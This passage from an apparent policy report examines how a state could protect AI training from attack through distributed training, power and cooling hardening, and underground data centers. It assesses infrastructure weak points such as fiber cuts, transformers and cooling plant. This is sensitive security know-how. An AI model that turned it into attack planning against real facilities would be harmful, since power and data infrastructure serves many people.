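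The team cut the model into 24 fragments. Learners exchange one fragment at each step while the chips keep training, so the whole model goes through the syncer every 24 steps. The syncer needs an update from only one learner to proceed, so if another stops responding, it merges the updates it has. It waits a little longer for others if there is time, and gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. A learner that returns after a long absence copies the current model from a working one.

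The main tests used models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. There were also two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (2.8 and 3.8 billion). Quality was close to that of standard training. At 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, against 67.8 and 56.2 for standard training.

The team also fine-tuned 5-billion-parameter models and found none of the collapse that Acker and colleagues had seen. The Decoupled DiLoCo model scored lower on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) and higher in mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). These results are reassuring, but leading models are hundreds of times larger, and small differences in quality could matter to a state that is already behind.

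Decoupled DiLoCo needs far less bandwidth than standard training. In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model at eight data centers, with one-second steps, standard training needed 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3, or 0.84 with 4-bit rounding. Lengthening the steps to five seconds cut the 0.84 to 0.17. If the requirement grows in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model with five-second steps would need about 34 gigabits per second, which four ordinary 10-gigabit links could carry.

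The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight learners spread across the United States. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a summary for Google DeepMind, Douillard (2026) reports that the links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second and that the run was more than 20 times faster than standard training over the same distances. The run was also about as fast as a Decoupled DiLoCo run in a single data center. According to the full paper, the comparison with standard training was somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

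To test resilience, the team simulated clusters in which each chip failed about once a year. With 1.2 million chips, one would fail about every 26 seconds. The table shows the share of cluster time used for useful training steps.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, stops for each failure | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Standard, continues on fewer chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
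| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

It is fairer to compare the 88 percent with 58 percent than with the 27 percent in Douillard's summary, because good standard software can already continue on fewer chips. The advantage is also smaller at the scale that a trailing state could manage. With 150,000 chips, more than any known Chinese site had in early 2026, eight learners raise useful work from 88 to 98 percent.

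Decoupled DiLoCo might help China more by letting it combine different chips. Learners exchange only weights, so each one can use its own type of chip. Google mixed two generations of its own chips in a 2-billion-parameter run and got about the same model quality as when every learner waited for the slowest. Nvidia and Huawei chips differ more, and small differences in how they calculate might cause problems. But engineers wouldn't have to make them work together inside a single learner.

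### Failed chips and destroyed sites

Random chip failures are a poor model of a military attack. In Google's simulation, the failures are small and independent, the chips return after a delay, and the network keeps working. Google also tested the temporary loss of whole learners, and training continued. A missile strike could permanently destroy several sites at once, along with the cables and the syncer. The two designs suggest the following effects on a run at eight equal sites.

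| Event | Exchange at every step | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| A chip fails | The whole run pauses while software removes the affected chips | One learner pauses and the others continue |
| An attack destroys one site for good | The run stops, then resumes at seven sites | The run continues at about seven-eighths of its speed |
| An attacker cuts off one site's fiber | The run stops until software reroutes the data or drops the site | The site trains alone, but much of that work is lost if the cut lasts |
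| An attack destroys the syncer | Does not apply, as there is no syncer | Learners can't merge their work until engineers restore the syncer |

Software cannot replace chips lost in an attack. If a run has 30 days to go and an attack destroys four of the eight sites, finishing takes about 60 days, compared with 300 days on a single surviving cluster with a tenth of the original capacity. As with any dispersed program, how many sites survive depends on the number of targets relative to the number of strikes the attacker can carry out.

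The state could shorten the delay by adding other clusters to the run. In one of Google's tests, a run began with four learners and at times grew to 16. This cut the training time by 38 percent, although the extra chips did at most half the work. After an attack, engineers could add chips from cloud companies or research institutes in the same way, if each new group was large enough to hold the model.

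The syncer also needs protection. Google's design assumes that when a learner goes missing, the part of the syncer assigned to it keeps running. That is reasonable when a few chips fail, but less so when a missile hits a building that houses both the learner and its part of the syncer. The syncer is cheap because it needs no AI chips, so a state could keep a standby copy elsewhere. The system also saves checkpoints for failures that the learners can't work around.

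Fiber is the easiest part of the network to attack. Nobody can guard thousands of kilometers of cable. Long routes need amplifiers, typically every 80 to 100 kilometers, and these are often in small unstaffed buildings. A saboteur needs only a digger or a saw to cut a cable, and the damage could pass for an accident. Repair crews can usually splice a cable within hours or days, but saboteurs can cut it again.

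In Epoch AI's ring, a single cut leaves every site connected because data can travel the other way around, though more slowly. Two well-chosen cuts divide the ring into groups of 11 and 12 sites. If the larger group continued training alone, the rest of the run would take almost twice as long, even though no data center was damaged. Extra cables across the ring would make it harder to split.

Low-communication training is much less vulnerable to such cuts. A run that needs 34 gigabits per second can move to a commercial cable or a railway's spare fiber, but one that needs 83 terabits per second has almost no alternative route. A state that expects sabotage might therefore train over fast fiber in normal times and change to low-communication training if an attacker cuts the cables. Engineers would have to test the change in advance because the two methods need different settings.

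### What the United States and China have done

American developers already train large models across several data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) names OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, but the distances between the sites are not public. Epoch AI reports that Google divided its Gemini 2.5 run among nearby buildings, and that Microsoft plans to link its large AI sites across several regions so that they can share training runs. Dividing a run among nearby buildings offers little protection from attack.

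Low-communication training has mostly stayed small. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest runs over the ordinary internet had used about a thousandth of the computation of leading models. These runs were growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for leading models. They come mainly from startups that pool other people's chips, so their small size reflects limited funding more than limits of the method.

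China's most publicized effort is the Future Network Test Facility, also called the China Environment for Network Innovation. China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025) reports that it connects 40 cities with over 55,000 kilometers of fiber and recently passed its national acceptance review. The best-known claim about it comes from the project's director, Liu Yunjie, who told the state-run Science and Technology Daily that the distant computing centers on the network achieve 98 percent of the efficiency of a single center (Gizmodo, 2025).

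That figure is plausible for a modest job. Epoch AI's design would lose at most 5 percent, and Google's 12-billion-parameter run lost almost nothing. But efficiency depends on the size of the model, the number of chips and how often they exchange results, so a run on 100,000 chips might not match the 98 percent from one test. Liu also told China Daily that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs over 500,000 rounds of training, at about 16 seconds each on the new network. That projection comes to about 93 days, a normal length for a large run, but Liu didn't report having finished such a model.

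In its main demonstration, the facility sent 72 terabytes from a radio telescope in Guizhou to a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours, or about 100 gigabits per second. That rate would be enough for low-communication training of a trillion-parameter model, but it is over 800 times too slow for the same model under Epoch AI's plan. The network may be able to carry more than it did in this test. However, Tom's Hardware describes it as an experimental research network, and China Daily reports that it can host 4,096 tests at once, so it isn't reserved for one developer's training run.

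Other Chinese tests with published details are small. Dai and colleagues used 64 Huawei chips in three data centers, with 120 kilometers of fiber and links of 3.2 terabits per second. Their improved pipeline took up to 9 percent less time per training step than an ordinary one. China Telecom and Huawei researchers describe another field test in *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*.

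Purple Mountain Laboratories (2025), a research institute in Nanjing, describes China's advanced compute as scarce, mixed and scattered in its white paper *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*. It mentions a trial across 1,500 kilometers by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two state telecom companies, which combined different types of chip, but complains that Chinese organizations publish few details of such work.

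The institute also says that Chinese developers might resist dispersal because those who train the largest models want all their chips in one building. If that is impossible, they choose at most three sites in the same city. The institute's own work is aimed instead at companies that adapt existing models with a few dozen chips at a time. China's national network could therefore become very good at distributing small jobs without making the country's largest training runs any safer.

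### Work that spreads more easily

Pretraining is the hardest part of AI development to disperse. Researchers' small experiments are easy to spread across sites, because each one usually fits at a single site and doesn't depend on the others. Generating synthetic data (text that one model produces to train another) is also easy to divide, since each site can generate its share independently and send the results later.

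Reinforcement learning takes more coordination. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which different sites can make separately. Epoch AI explains that these sites can work with weights two to five updates old, so they needn't stop whenever the model changes.

The startup Prime Intellect trained its 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 this way. More than 800 machines made the attempts, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model. A state that divided its work in the same proportion could spread four-fifths of a reinforcement learning run's compute across many sites. Losing a tenth of that dispersed compute would slow the run slightly, but losing the site that updates the model would stop it until another cluster took over. That cluster would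 need only a fifth of the total compute.

Each site must still receive new weights regularly. Sending a 2-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit link, so poorly connected sites would often work with an old version. Every extra copy of the weights also increases the risk of theft.

Epoch AI expects that much of the compute in a future 10-gigawatt cluster would go into reinforcement learning and synthetic data. If so, a trailing state could keep pretraining at a few well-connected sites and scatter most of its other chips with little loss of efficiency. The pretraining sites would then be the most important to protect.

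## Protecting power supply and cooling

A state that concentrates its pretraining at a few sites has to keep them supplied with electricity and cooling. The chips are inside buildings, but much of the power and cooling equipment is outdoors. This equipment costs far less than the chips, though some of it takes years to arrive.

### From the power line to the chips

Electricity reaches a large site over high-voltage lines. Transformers at the site's substation lower the voltage, and switchgear (large switches and circuit breakers) distributes the power among the buildings. If the grid fails, batteries supply power for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Pumps circulate coolant that carries the chips' heat to the chillers or cooling towers outside.

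The replacement times below are for the American market. Those for transformers come from industry surveys and analysts, and the others are rougher.

| Part | What is exposed | Time to replace | Can it be sheltered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines | Many kilometers of wire and towers | Days to weeks | Only as buried cable, which is expensive |
| Main transformers | A few very large units, usually outdoors | Two to four years without a spare | Yes, in concrete |
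| Switchgear and controls | Outdoor equipment and light buildings | Often a year or more | Yes, indoors or underground |
| Batteries | Cabinets or containers near the chips | Months | Yes |
| Backup generators | Rows of engines with fuel tanks | One to two years for large ones | Partly, because they need air and an exhaust |
| Pumps and pipes | Little, as most are indoors | Weeks to months | Yes |
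| Chillers and cooling towers | Large units on roofs and in yards | About six months to a year | Hardly, because they need moving air |

Generators can't replace the grid for long at this scale. A site drawing one gigawatt (GW) from diesel engines that are 40 percent efficient would burn about 6,000 cubic meters of fuel a day, enough to fill 200 tanker trucks. Generators can cover a short outage or allow an orderly shutdown, but an attack that cut the grid connection for a month would almost certainly stop the site.

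### How long a transformer takes

Large transformers are difficult to replace because manufacturers design most of them for one place in the grid. The Congressional Research Service's 2015 report *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* describes a unit that weighs 435 tons with its cooling oil. Design alone can take three or four months, and workers wind the copper wire by hand. In 2010, American buyers typically waited between 5 and 16 months for a large transformer.

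The wait for transformers is now much longer. Power Magazine cites a survey from the second quarter of 2025 in which the wait averaged 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power plants to the grid. By May 2026, high-capacity transformers could take as long as four years, according to analysts cited in pv magazine (2026). Transformers Magazine's *Transformer Shortage Fuels Grid Investment* (2026) reports that waits for large units have more than doubled since 2019.

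The shortage of large power transformers will not ease soon. *美国电网设备短缺加剧* (赵, 2026) reports that the United States imports about 80 percent of these transformers, that only one American company makes the special steel for their cores, and that new factories will open around 2028. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a November 2026 Johns Hopkins University study that projects supply falling well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages possible by 2030. According to *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026), a trade disruption would raise the shortfall to 25 percent.

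China would struggle to replace its chips after an attack, but it could replace its power equipment faster than the United States could. It is the largest maker of transformers and, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, accounts for more than 70 percent of the world's transformer steel. A Chinese operator with government backing could probably get a large transformer in months by going to the front of a domestic factory's queue. This advantage would shrink in a long war if many sites needed transformers at once or if the enemy bombed the factories.

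Gas turbines may take even longer to obtain than transformers. In 2025, manufacturers quoted some buyers waits of five years or more for large models. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft. China makes its own steam turbines for coal plants but still depends on foreign technology for the largest gas turbines. China is also the world's biggest producer of air-conditioning equipment, so chillers should be among the easier items for it to replace.

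### Why a gigawatt site can't be sealed

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. A site that draws 1 GW gives off about 86 terajoules (TJ) of heat a day. A designer who buried the site and closed every opening would have to store this heat underground.

Water is a good store of heat. Warming a cubic meter by one degree Celsius takes about 4.2 megajoules (MJ), so warming it by 40 degrees takes 167 MJ. The volume needed each day is

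86,400,000 MJ ÷ 167 MJ per cubic meter ≈ 520,000 cubic meters

That is over 200 Olympic swimming pools of cold water a day, and once the water has absorbed the heat, it can't be reused until it cools. The 1.5 million cubic meters of caves that workers dug at Plant 816 would hold about three days' supply. The surrounding rock wouldn't help much with cooling, because it stores only about half as much heat per cubic meter as water and conducts it slowly.

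Evaporating the same amount of water removes far more heat, about 2,400 MJ per cubic meter. The site would then need about 36,000 cubic meters a day, or about 420 liters a second. For comparison, the Modern War Institute reports that some larger data centers use up to 5 million gallons (about 19,000 cubic meters) a day. But the vapor has to escape, and new water has to come in from a river, a reservoir or wells. In dry places such as Inner Mongolia, that much water may not be available.

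Cooling with air alone uses no water but needs very large openings. If the air warms by 20 degrees, the site needs about 41,000 cubic meters of it a second. Even at 10 meters a second, the speed of a brisk wind, that flow needs an intake of 4,100 square meters, more than half a soccer field, and an outlet at least as big. Cooling with water from a river or deep lake would leave less equipment exposed. If the water warms by 10 degrees, the site would need 24 cubic meters a second, and the intakes could lie below the surface. However, few places have that much water near solid rock and high-capacity power lines.

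A gigawatt site must stay connected to the surface to get rid of its heat, however well its chips are sheltered. An enemy who can't reach the chips may still be able to stop them by damaging the equipment that carries the heat away. The warm exhaust can also help a rival find the site. Stored cold water is useful only for short interruptions. About 3,600 cubic meters would absorb ten minutes of heat, which is long enough to save a checkpoint and shut down safely.

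China's sites are smaller, which makes the problem easier at each one. Cooling the 170 megawatts of computers at Horinger by evaporation would take about 6,100 cubic meters of water a day. However, Huawei's chips do less computing per unit of electricity. By Epoch AI's figures, Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and Colossus 2 about 0.85. For the same amount of compute, a program that runs on Huawei's current chips has to protect about two and a half times as much power and cooling equipment.

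### Repairs after attacks on power grids

How long an outage lasts depends mostly on whether the attack destroys equipment. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO aircraft scattered conductive graphite fibers over parts of Serbia's grid. The fibers short-circuited the grid and cut power to about 70 percent of the country, but they did little lasting damage, and crews restored most of the supply within about a day. NATO used the fibers again a few days later and then switched to explosive bombs, which caused damage that took much longer to repair.

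A data center with working generators could keep running through an outage like the first one. Without generators, a training run would lose the day and any work done since the last checkpoint. Repeated outages would do more harm, especially if the attacker could cause them faster than crews could clean up.

In April 2013, unknown gunmen fired on an electrical substation at Metcalf, California, for nearly 19 minutes. ASIS International's *Utility Attacks* (2014) reports that they knocked out 17 large transformers and caused more than $15 million in damage. The utility, PG&E, restored the substation in 27 days, far less time than ordering new transformers would have taken, because crews could repair the damaged ones. Grid operators avoided a general blackout by drawing electricity from other power plants, and large customers hardly noticed.

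PG&E later announced that it would spend $100 million over three years on substation security, more than six times the reported damage. E&E News' *Substation attack is new evidence of grid vulnerability* reports that Garkane, a smaller utility with fewer resources, relied on a portable backup transformer after someone shot at one of its transformers. The repair would cost up to $1 million. Metcalf is reassuring for a data center only if the center has another connection to the grid, because a site that depended on all 17 transformers would have lost grid power for most of a month.

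### Ukraine's substation shelters

Ukraine has tested physical protection of a power grid on a larger scale than any other country. Russia began mass attacks on the grid in October 2022, at first mainly on high-voltage substations. *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by the outlet Business Censor, reports that the government settled on three levels of protection in the summer of 2023. The state grid company, Ukrenergo, took charge of protecting 63 substations, and the government's Restoration Agency took charge of 22. Ukrenergo has since started putting whole substations underground.

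| Protection | Built to stop | Approximate cost | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level I: sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with sand or stone) | Flying fragments | Lowest of the three | In place around Ukrenergo's key equipment |
| Level II: concrete structure around a transformer | Direct hits by attack drones | $3 million per transformer at Ukrenergo, $5 to 12 million at the Restoration Agency | 69 transformers in service under cover by October 2025; 235 structures by November 2026 |
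| Level III: large permanent structure | Direct hits by individual missiles | $100 million per substation, by contract value | None finished by October 2025, with work 10 to 56 percent complete |
| Underground substation | Heavy attack | Tens of millions of dollars each | One finished by February 2026 and another under way |

Level II protection has worked well. The head of the Restoration Agency told donors in January 2026 that some sites had taken up to 12 direct drone hits in a day without losing a transformer, according to NV's *Ukraine secures dozens of power substations*. UNN's *Almost all substations in Ukraine have received 2nd level protection* reports that Ukraine's energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, puts the record at 20 hits on one structure. Missiles are more dangerous. A parliamentary commission cited by Business Censor had recorded one missile that broke through a Level II shelter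 and destroyed the transformer inside. In November 2026, the state news agency quoted Shmyhal as saying that a ballistic missile had hit a protected facility only once in six months (Ukrinform, 2026).

Level III was too expensive for Ukraine. The Restoration Agency signed contracts worth 98 billion hryvnias (over $2 billion) for 22 substations. Foreign donors wouldn't pay for an untested design, and the government began halting work at most sites in 2024. UNN's *The construction of the third level of protection has begun* describes Shmyhal's plan to finish only one or two as an experiment. By late 2025 the agency had spent at least 16 billion hryvnias (about $370 million) on structures that provided no protection.

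Even the cheaper shelters were slow to build, and the Restoration Agency needed two years to complete 46. Builders can't work on a whole substation at once because they must first switch off the equipment they are covering, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo completes 1st stage of passive protection for critical equipment* (2025) explains. Corruption added to the cost and delay. The commission found that the Restoration Agency paid three to four times the market price. According to Aris's *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* (2026), the nuclear plants' substations remained largely unprotected because officials' associates had siphoned off the money. Secrecy makes such theft easier, so a state hardening secret AI sites would face the same risk.

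Ukrainian officials disagree about how much of the grid is now protected. Shmyhal says almost all substations have Level II protection. Serhii Nahorniak, a member of parliament from the governing party, says only a third of Ukrenergo's 330-kilovolt transformers are in concrete, according to Texty.org.ua's *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах* (2026). He counts 84 substations with two or three transformers each, or sometimes more. A third of those would be at least 55 to 85 transformers, which fits the 69 that the commission counted in 2025. The minister's 235 structures may include other companies' equipment, and a substation can count as protected when some of its transformers are still exposed. Nahorniak also says only four of the 11 transformers at the substations feeding Kyiv had shelters in October, according to Bondarenko's *Семь из одиннадцати без защиты* (2026). In the surrounding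 region, shelters at 26 smaller substations were 55 percent complete in November, according to 24 Канал's *Готово лише на 55%*.

Partial protection has redirected the attacks. Nahorniak says that Russia no longer tries to break the concrete and instead hits transformers protected only by gabions. He also wants underground buildings for the relay systems that control each substation. Three exist, and he says they have worked, but 84 substations need one. If a data center's owner covered its transformers but left the controls or cooling plant exposed, an attacker could target those instead.

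Ukraine's grid has continued to suffer heavy losses. h.ua's *З вересня Росія завдала понад 350 ударів по українській енергетиці* (2026) cites Shmyhal's count of more than 800 pieces of equipment damaged in September and October, about 350 of them beyond repair. By mid-November he counted over 1,000 strikes since September, mostly on high-voltage substations, and said repairs needed much more equipment, Ukrinform reports. But he also says crews now restore facilities in days instead of months, and credits the shelters, some 20,000 repair workers and more than 8,000 tons of stockpiled equipment.

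### What such shelters would do for a data center

The same protection would be much more affordable for an AI data center than for Ukraine's grid. At the price per megawatt of Horinger's first building, a gigawatt site would cost about $38 billion. If the site had six main transformers, Level II shelters for them would cost about $18 million at Ukrenergo's price, or 0.05 percent of the total. Even the $100 million that Ukraine agreed to pay for a Level III structure would add only about 0.3 percent. Builders could put up the shelters while the rest of the site was under construction, without switching anything off.

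The main doubt is whether concrete would stop American weapons. Russia's Shahed drones usually carry 50 to 90 kilograms of explosive, while a standard heavy American bomb weighs over 900 kilograms. The evidence from Ukraine therefore mostly concerns cheap drones, fragments and saboteurs with light weapons. A Level II shelter mainly forces a stronger attacker to use a better weapon on each transformer. That may still be worth $3 million, because the attacker has a limited supply of such weapons.

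Shelters can't cover everything. The head of Ukraine's Restoration Agency estimated that enclosing a large thermal power plant would take about five years and a structure like the one over the Chornobyl reactor, so Ukraine covers only selected parts of its plants. A roof over a cooling tower that was strong enough to stop a missile would also block the air. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) casts doubt on whether hardening can reliably protect data centers against sustained attacks by swarms of cheap drones or against disruption of the power systems that serve them.

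### Spares, other supplies and running slower

Spare transformers are probably the best value. The Congressional Research Service cites factory prices of $2 million to $7.5 million, depending on voltage, and prices have risen by 77 percent since 2019. At up to $13 million each, three spares for a gigawatt site would add about 0.1 percent to its cost and could cut the wait for a replacement from years to the few weeks needed for transport and installation. The owner must store them away from the substation, or one attack could destroy both. The storage yard then becomes a target, as do the roads and bridges that can carry several hundred tons. One stock of spares can serve all the sites if they use the same transformer design.

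A second grid connection helps if it comes from a different substation over a different route. At an assumed $2 million per kilometer, 100 kilometers of new line would cost $200 million, or 0.5 percent of the site's cost. Each line must be able to carry the whole load, so half the combined capacity is normally idle. An attacker then has to cut both lines, but the second adds little if both depend on the same regional grid.

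On-site generation makes a site independent of the grid but costs much more. A gigawatt gas plant costs $2 billion or more at recent American prices, over 5 percent of the cost of the site, though the owner then buys less electricity. American developers are building such plants quickly to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but Brookings points out that they still compete for scarce turbines and gas. One planned campus in Utah would have its own 9-gigawatt power station and a dedicated gas pipeline, according to the Modern War Institute.

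The pipeline then becomes the obvious target. A gigawatt gas plant that is 50 percent efficient burns about 4.5 million cubic meters a day, so storage tanks could not supply it for long. Coal is easier to store, and China has plenty of it. A coal plant of the same output would need about 9,000 tons a day, so a pile of 270,000 tons would last a month. But the plant is large and easy to find, and Ukraine's experience suggests it is nearly impossible to shelter. It also adds to the heat problem, since a coal plant that is 40 percent efficient gives off 1.5 GW of heat for every gigawatt of electricity.

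Solar panels with batteries are harder to destroy because they cover so much ground. Supplying a steady gigawatt would take around 5 GW of panels and enough batteries to last the night. China could build the panels more cheaply than anyone else. Several days of cloud would still force the site to slow down or draw on the grid. The substation that collects the power would also need protection.

The owner can divide the cooling plant into separate blocks, each with its own pumps and pipes. Suppose a gigawatt site has 22 blocks that can each remove 50 megawatts of heat, two more than it needs. An attack that destroys five of them leaves enough cooling for 850 megawatts, whereas a site with one central plant might lose all of its cooling. The extra blocks cost money and take up land, and engineers have more valves and connecting pipes to maintain. Dividing the plant also gives the attacker more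 targets, although destroying any one of them does less damage.

A site that has lost some of its power or cooling can keep more of its compute by slowing all its chips than by switching some off. Chips use less energy per calculation when they run slower, because they can then work at a lower voltage. If cutting power by 15 percent reduced speed by 7 percent (an invented but plausible figure), the damaged site with 850 megawatts of cooling would keep 93 percent of its compute, compared with 85 percent if it switched off 15 percent of its chips. Preparing for this costs almost nothing beyond software that can lower the power of the whole cluster within seconds. Deeper cuts bring smaller savings, since idle chips, memory and network equipment still draw power, so a site that has lost most of its cooling has to shut down many of its chips entirely.

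## Building data centers underground

Concrete shelters can protect transformers from drones, but a state that expects attacks with heavy American bombs may also want to put its chips under rock. Companies already run data centers in mines, tunnels and bunkers. The known examples are far smaller than a modern AI campus, and strategists disagree about whether a state could build a campus of that size underground in time for it to matter.

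### What rock stops

A bomb that explodes in the open sends most of its energy into the air, and a few meters of rock or reinforced concrete will stop the fragments and most of the blast. A penetrating bomb has a long, narrow steel case and a delayed fuse, so it drives into the ground before exploding and sends much more of its energy into the rock.

How deep a bunker-busting bomb penetrates depends on its weight, width and speed and on the strength of the rock. The heaviest American model, the GBU-57, weighs about 13.6 metric tons, and the United States used it in 2025 against Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow. The usual figure of 60 meters for its reach probably applies to soft ground. Standard penetration formulas suggest about 10 meters in hard, unbroken rock. An attacker can go deeper by dropping several bombs on the same spot.

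When a bomb hits, the shock travels well beyond the hole and can tear slabs of rock from a cavern's ceiling, so builders pin the ceiling with long steel bolts and may mount the server racks on springs. A hundred meters of good granite would probably protect the chips from any conventional bomb, but a large nuclear weapon that exploded just below the surface could still collapse tunnels at that depth.

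### Shallow halls, old mines and new caverns

The quickest method is to dig a pit, build a hall of thick concrete in it and cover the roof with soil and another slab. Builders can do this almost anywhere, including next to existing power lines. Such a hall should stop drones and many ordinary bombs, but heavy penetrating bombs would probably get through.

An old mine offers much more cover and is already excavated. 3i Infrastructure's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter*, an investor's description of a site in a former Norwegian mine, credits the mine with lower construction costs. But few mines have wide halls in strong, dry rock near a large power supply. Most of China's mines are coal mines, which often have weak rock and may contain gas or flood.

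A state that digs a new cavern can choose the depth and the type of rock, but it has to finish excavating before it can install any chips.

### Underground data centers that exist

*Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes underground data centers as an expensive niche of the industry. The table lists the main recent examples.

| Site | Setting | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
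| Lefdal, Norway | Former mine, some 700 meters inside a mountain | 37 MW in operation, 43 MW under construction | Research and commercial computing |
| Tencent Qixing, Guizhou | Five tunnels in a hill 100 meters high | Over 30,000 square meters of tunnels | Tencent's most valuable data |
| Oracle, Jerusalem | 50 meters below ground, under an office tower | 14,000 square meters on four floors | Public cloud services |
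| Techtonic, Bet Shemesh, Israel | Underground hall | 16 MW, planned for 2025 | Commercial server hall |
| MedOne, several sites in Israel | Underground halls | About 10 MW at each of two new sites | Keeping companies running in a war |
| Intacture, Italian Dolomites | 100 meters down in a working mine | €50 million project, opened June 2026 | Public-private data center |

Lefdal has the largest known power capacity of any single site in the table. 3i Infrastructure gave the figure when it agreed to buy a majority stake. HPE (2025), which built Lefdal's supercomputer, Olivia, says the machine serves national research and AI work. Oladimeji (2026) reports that the owners announced the project in 2015 and opened it in 2017, and that most of the mine's 75 halls are still unused.

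Lefdal's owners have also moved power equipment into the rock. Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW* describes new transformers in separate halls deep in the mountain, partly to protect them from drones. But Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* notes that the site has only one way in and out. A single entrance is easier to guard, but an attacker who collapsed it would trap everyone and everything inside.

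Tencent buried only part of its campus. China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) reports that the whole site can hold 300,000 servers, 50,000 of them in the tunnels. If each server drew 400 watts, a reasonable guess for ordinary machines, the tunnels would need about 20 MW. Data Center Dynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou* reports that Tencent designed the tunnels to the highest civil air defense standards, and TechNode's *Tencent to store its most valuable data in Guizhou* (2018) reports that trial operation began in May 2018.

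Israeli companies build underground because they expect rockets. Oracle claims that its Jerusalem site would keep running after a direct missile hit, according to The Algemeiner's *Oracle Opens First of Two Cloud Data Centers in Israel* (2021). Techtonic makes a similar claim about missiles, Data Center Dynamics reports. But Oracle's site is less protected than its 50-meter depth suggests, because much of that depth is empty space instead of rock. Data Center Dynamics' *Oracle opens Israeli cloud region in Jerusalem* places the halls beneath five levels of parking. MedOne's new sites are small, according to Blackridge Research's figures, and a promotional release carried by Mammoth Times (2026) gives 250 MW as the eventual total for all the company's sites.

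The newest site is in Italy, where ServerNews (2026) reports that Intacture's neighbors in the mine are stores of apples, cheese and sparkling wine.

The most ambitious plans are in the United Arab Emirates, which began rethinking its five-gigawatt AI campus after the Iranian attacks. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials are considering putting some of the data centers underground, storing the most sensitive data inside mountains, spreading the later phases over several locations, and adding air defenses. However, builders are continuing with the first gigawatt above ground, with some modifications.

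All of these sites are small next to the largest AI campuses. Colossus 2, with 1,246 MW, has almost 34 times Lefdal's current capacity. Lefdal could eventually reach UBS's figure of over 200 MW, about a sixth of Colossus 2. China's current sites are closer in size to these underground ones. The computers at Huawei's Horinger campus draw 170 MW, which a mine like Lefdal could house if it had enough power and cooling. Burying China's clusters at their current size would therefore go well beyond existing practice, but not nearly as far as burying a gigawatt campus.

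### How much rock a gigawatt needs

An estimate for a new cavern starts with floor space. Baxtel's *Lefdal Underground Mine* gives the mine's potential area as 120,000 square meters, or 600 square meters per megawatt at 200 MW. AI racks use more power per square meter, so the middle case assumes half that area per megawatt and the low case a quarter. Lefdal's access road is 8.5 meters high, and Tencent's two-story tunnels have entrances about 15 meters high, so 8 meters per floor is a reasonable middle figure for height.

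The estimate also has to include access tunnels, shafts and rooms for equipment. These add between 30 and 100 percent here, which is an assumption. In the middle case:

1,000 MW × 300 m² × 8 m × 1.5 = 3.6 million cubic meters

Digging costs vary widely. Plain blasting and bolting in good Norwegian rock costs roughly $100 per cubic meter. The Jurong Rock Caverns, an oil store some 130 meters under Singapore, cost about $750 million, including equipment, for 1.47 million cubic meters of storage, or about $510 per cubic meter.

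The estimate of excavation speed assumes that crews work at ten rock faces at once. Each face has an area of 100 square meters and advances 4 meters a day, a typical pace for drilling and blasting in sound rock. Over 350 working days, the crews would remove 1.4 million cubic meters.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area per megawatt | 150 m² | 300 m² | 600 m² |
| Height of halls | 7 m | 8 m | 10 m |
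| Extra space for tunnels and equipment | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Rock to remove | 1.4 million m³ | 3.6 million m³ | 12 million m³ |
| Digging cost per cubic meter | $100 | $200 | $500 |
| Total digging cost | $140 million | $720 million | $6 billion |
| Digging time | 1 year | 2.6 years | 8.6 years |

The low case is about the size of the caves at Plant 816, China's unfinished underground reactor, and the middle case is more than twice as large. Crews there used 1960s methods in extremely hard rock, so their pace is a poor guide to modern digging speeds. But Singapore took from 2007 to 2014 to build and open the Jurong caverns, so the digging times in the table may be optimistic. A state could dig faster by working at more faces at once, but it would need more entrances or shafts to reach them, which would give an attacker more targets.

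Equipping the caverns would also cost more than equipping a surface building, because of the blast doors, ventilation, waterproofing and long pipes. The middle case has as much floor space as nine of the buildings described in Voltgrid News' *Galaxy Digital Registers $1.3B, 349,594 sq ft Helios 5 Building in Texas* (2026), which would together cost about $12 billion. If working underground added 10, 25 or 50 percent to that (all three figures are guesses), the total extra cost of burial would be about $1.3 billion, $3.7 billion or $12 billion. A gigawatt site costs about $38 billion at the price of Horinger's first building, so burial would add 3, 10 or 32 percent in the low, middle and high cases.

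### The case against burial

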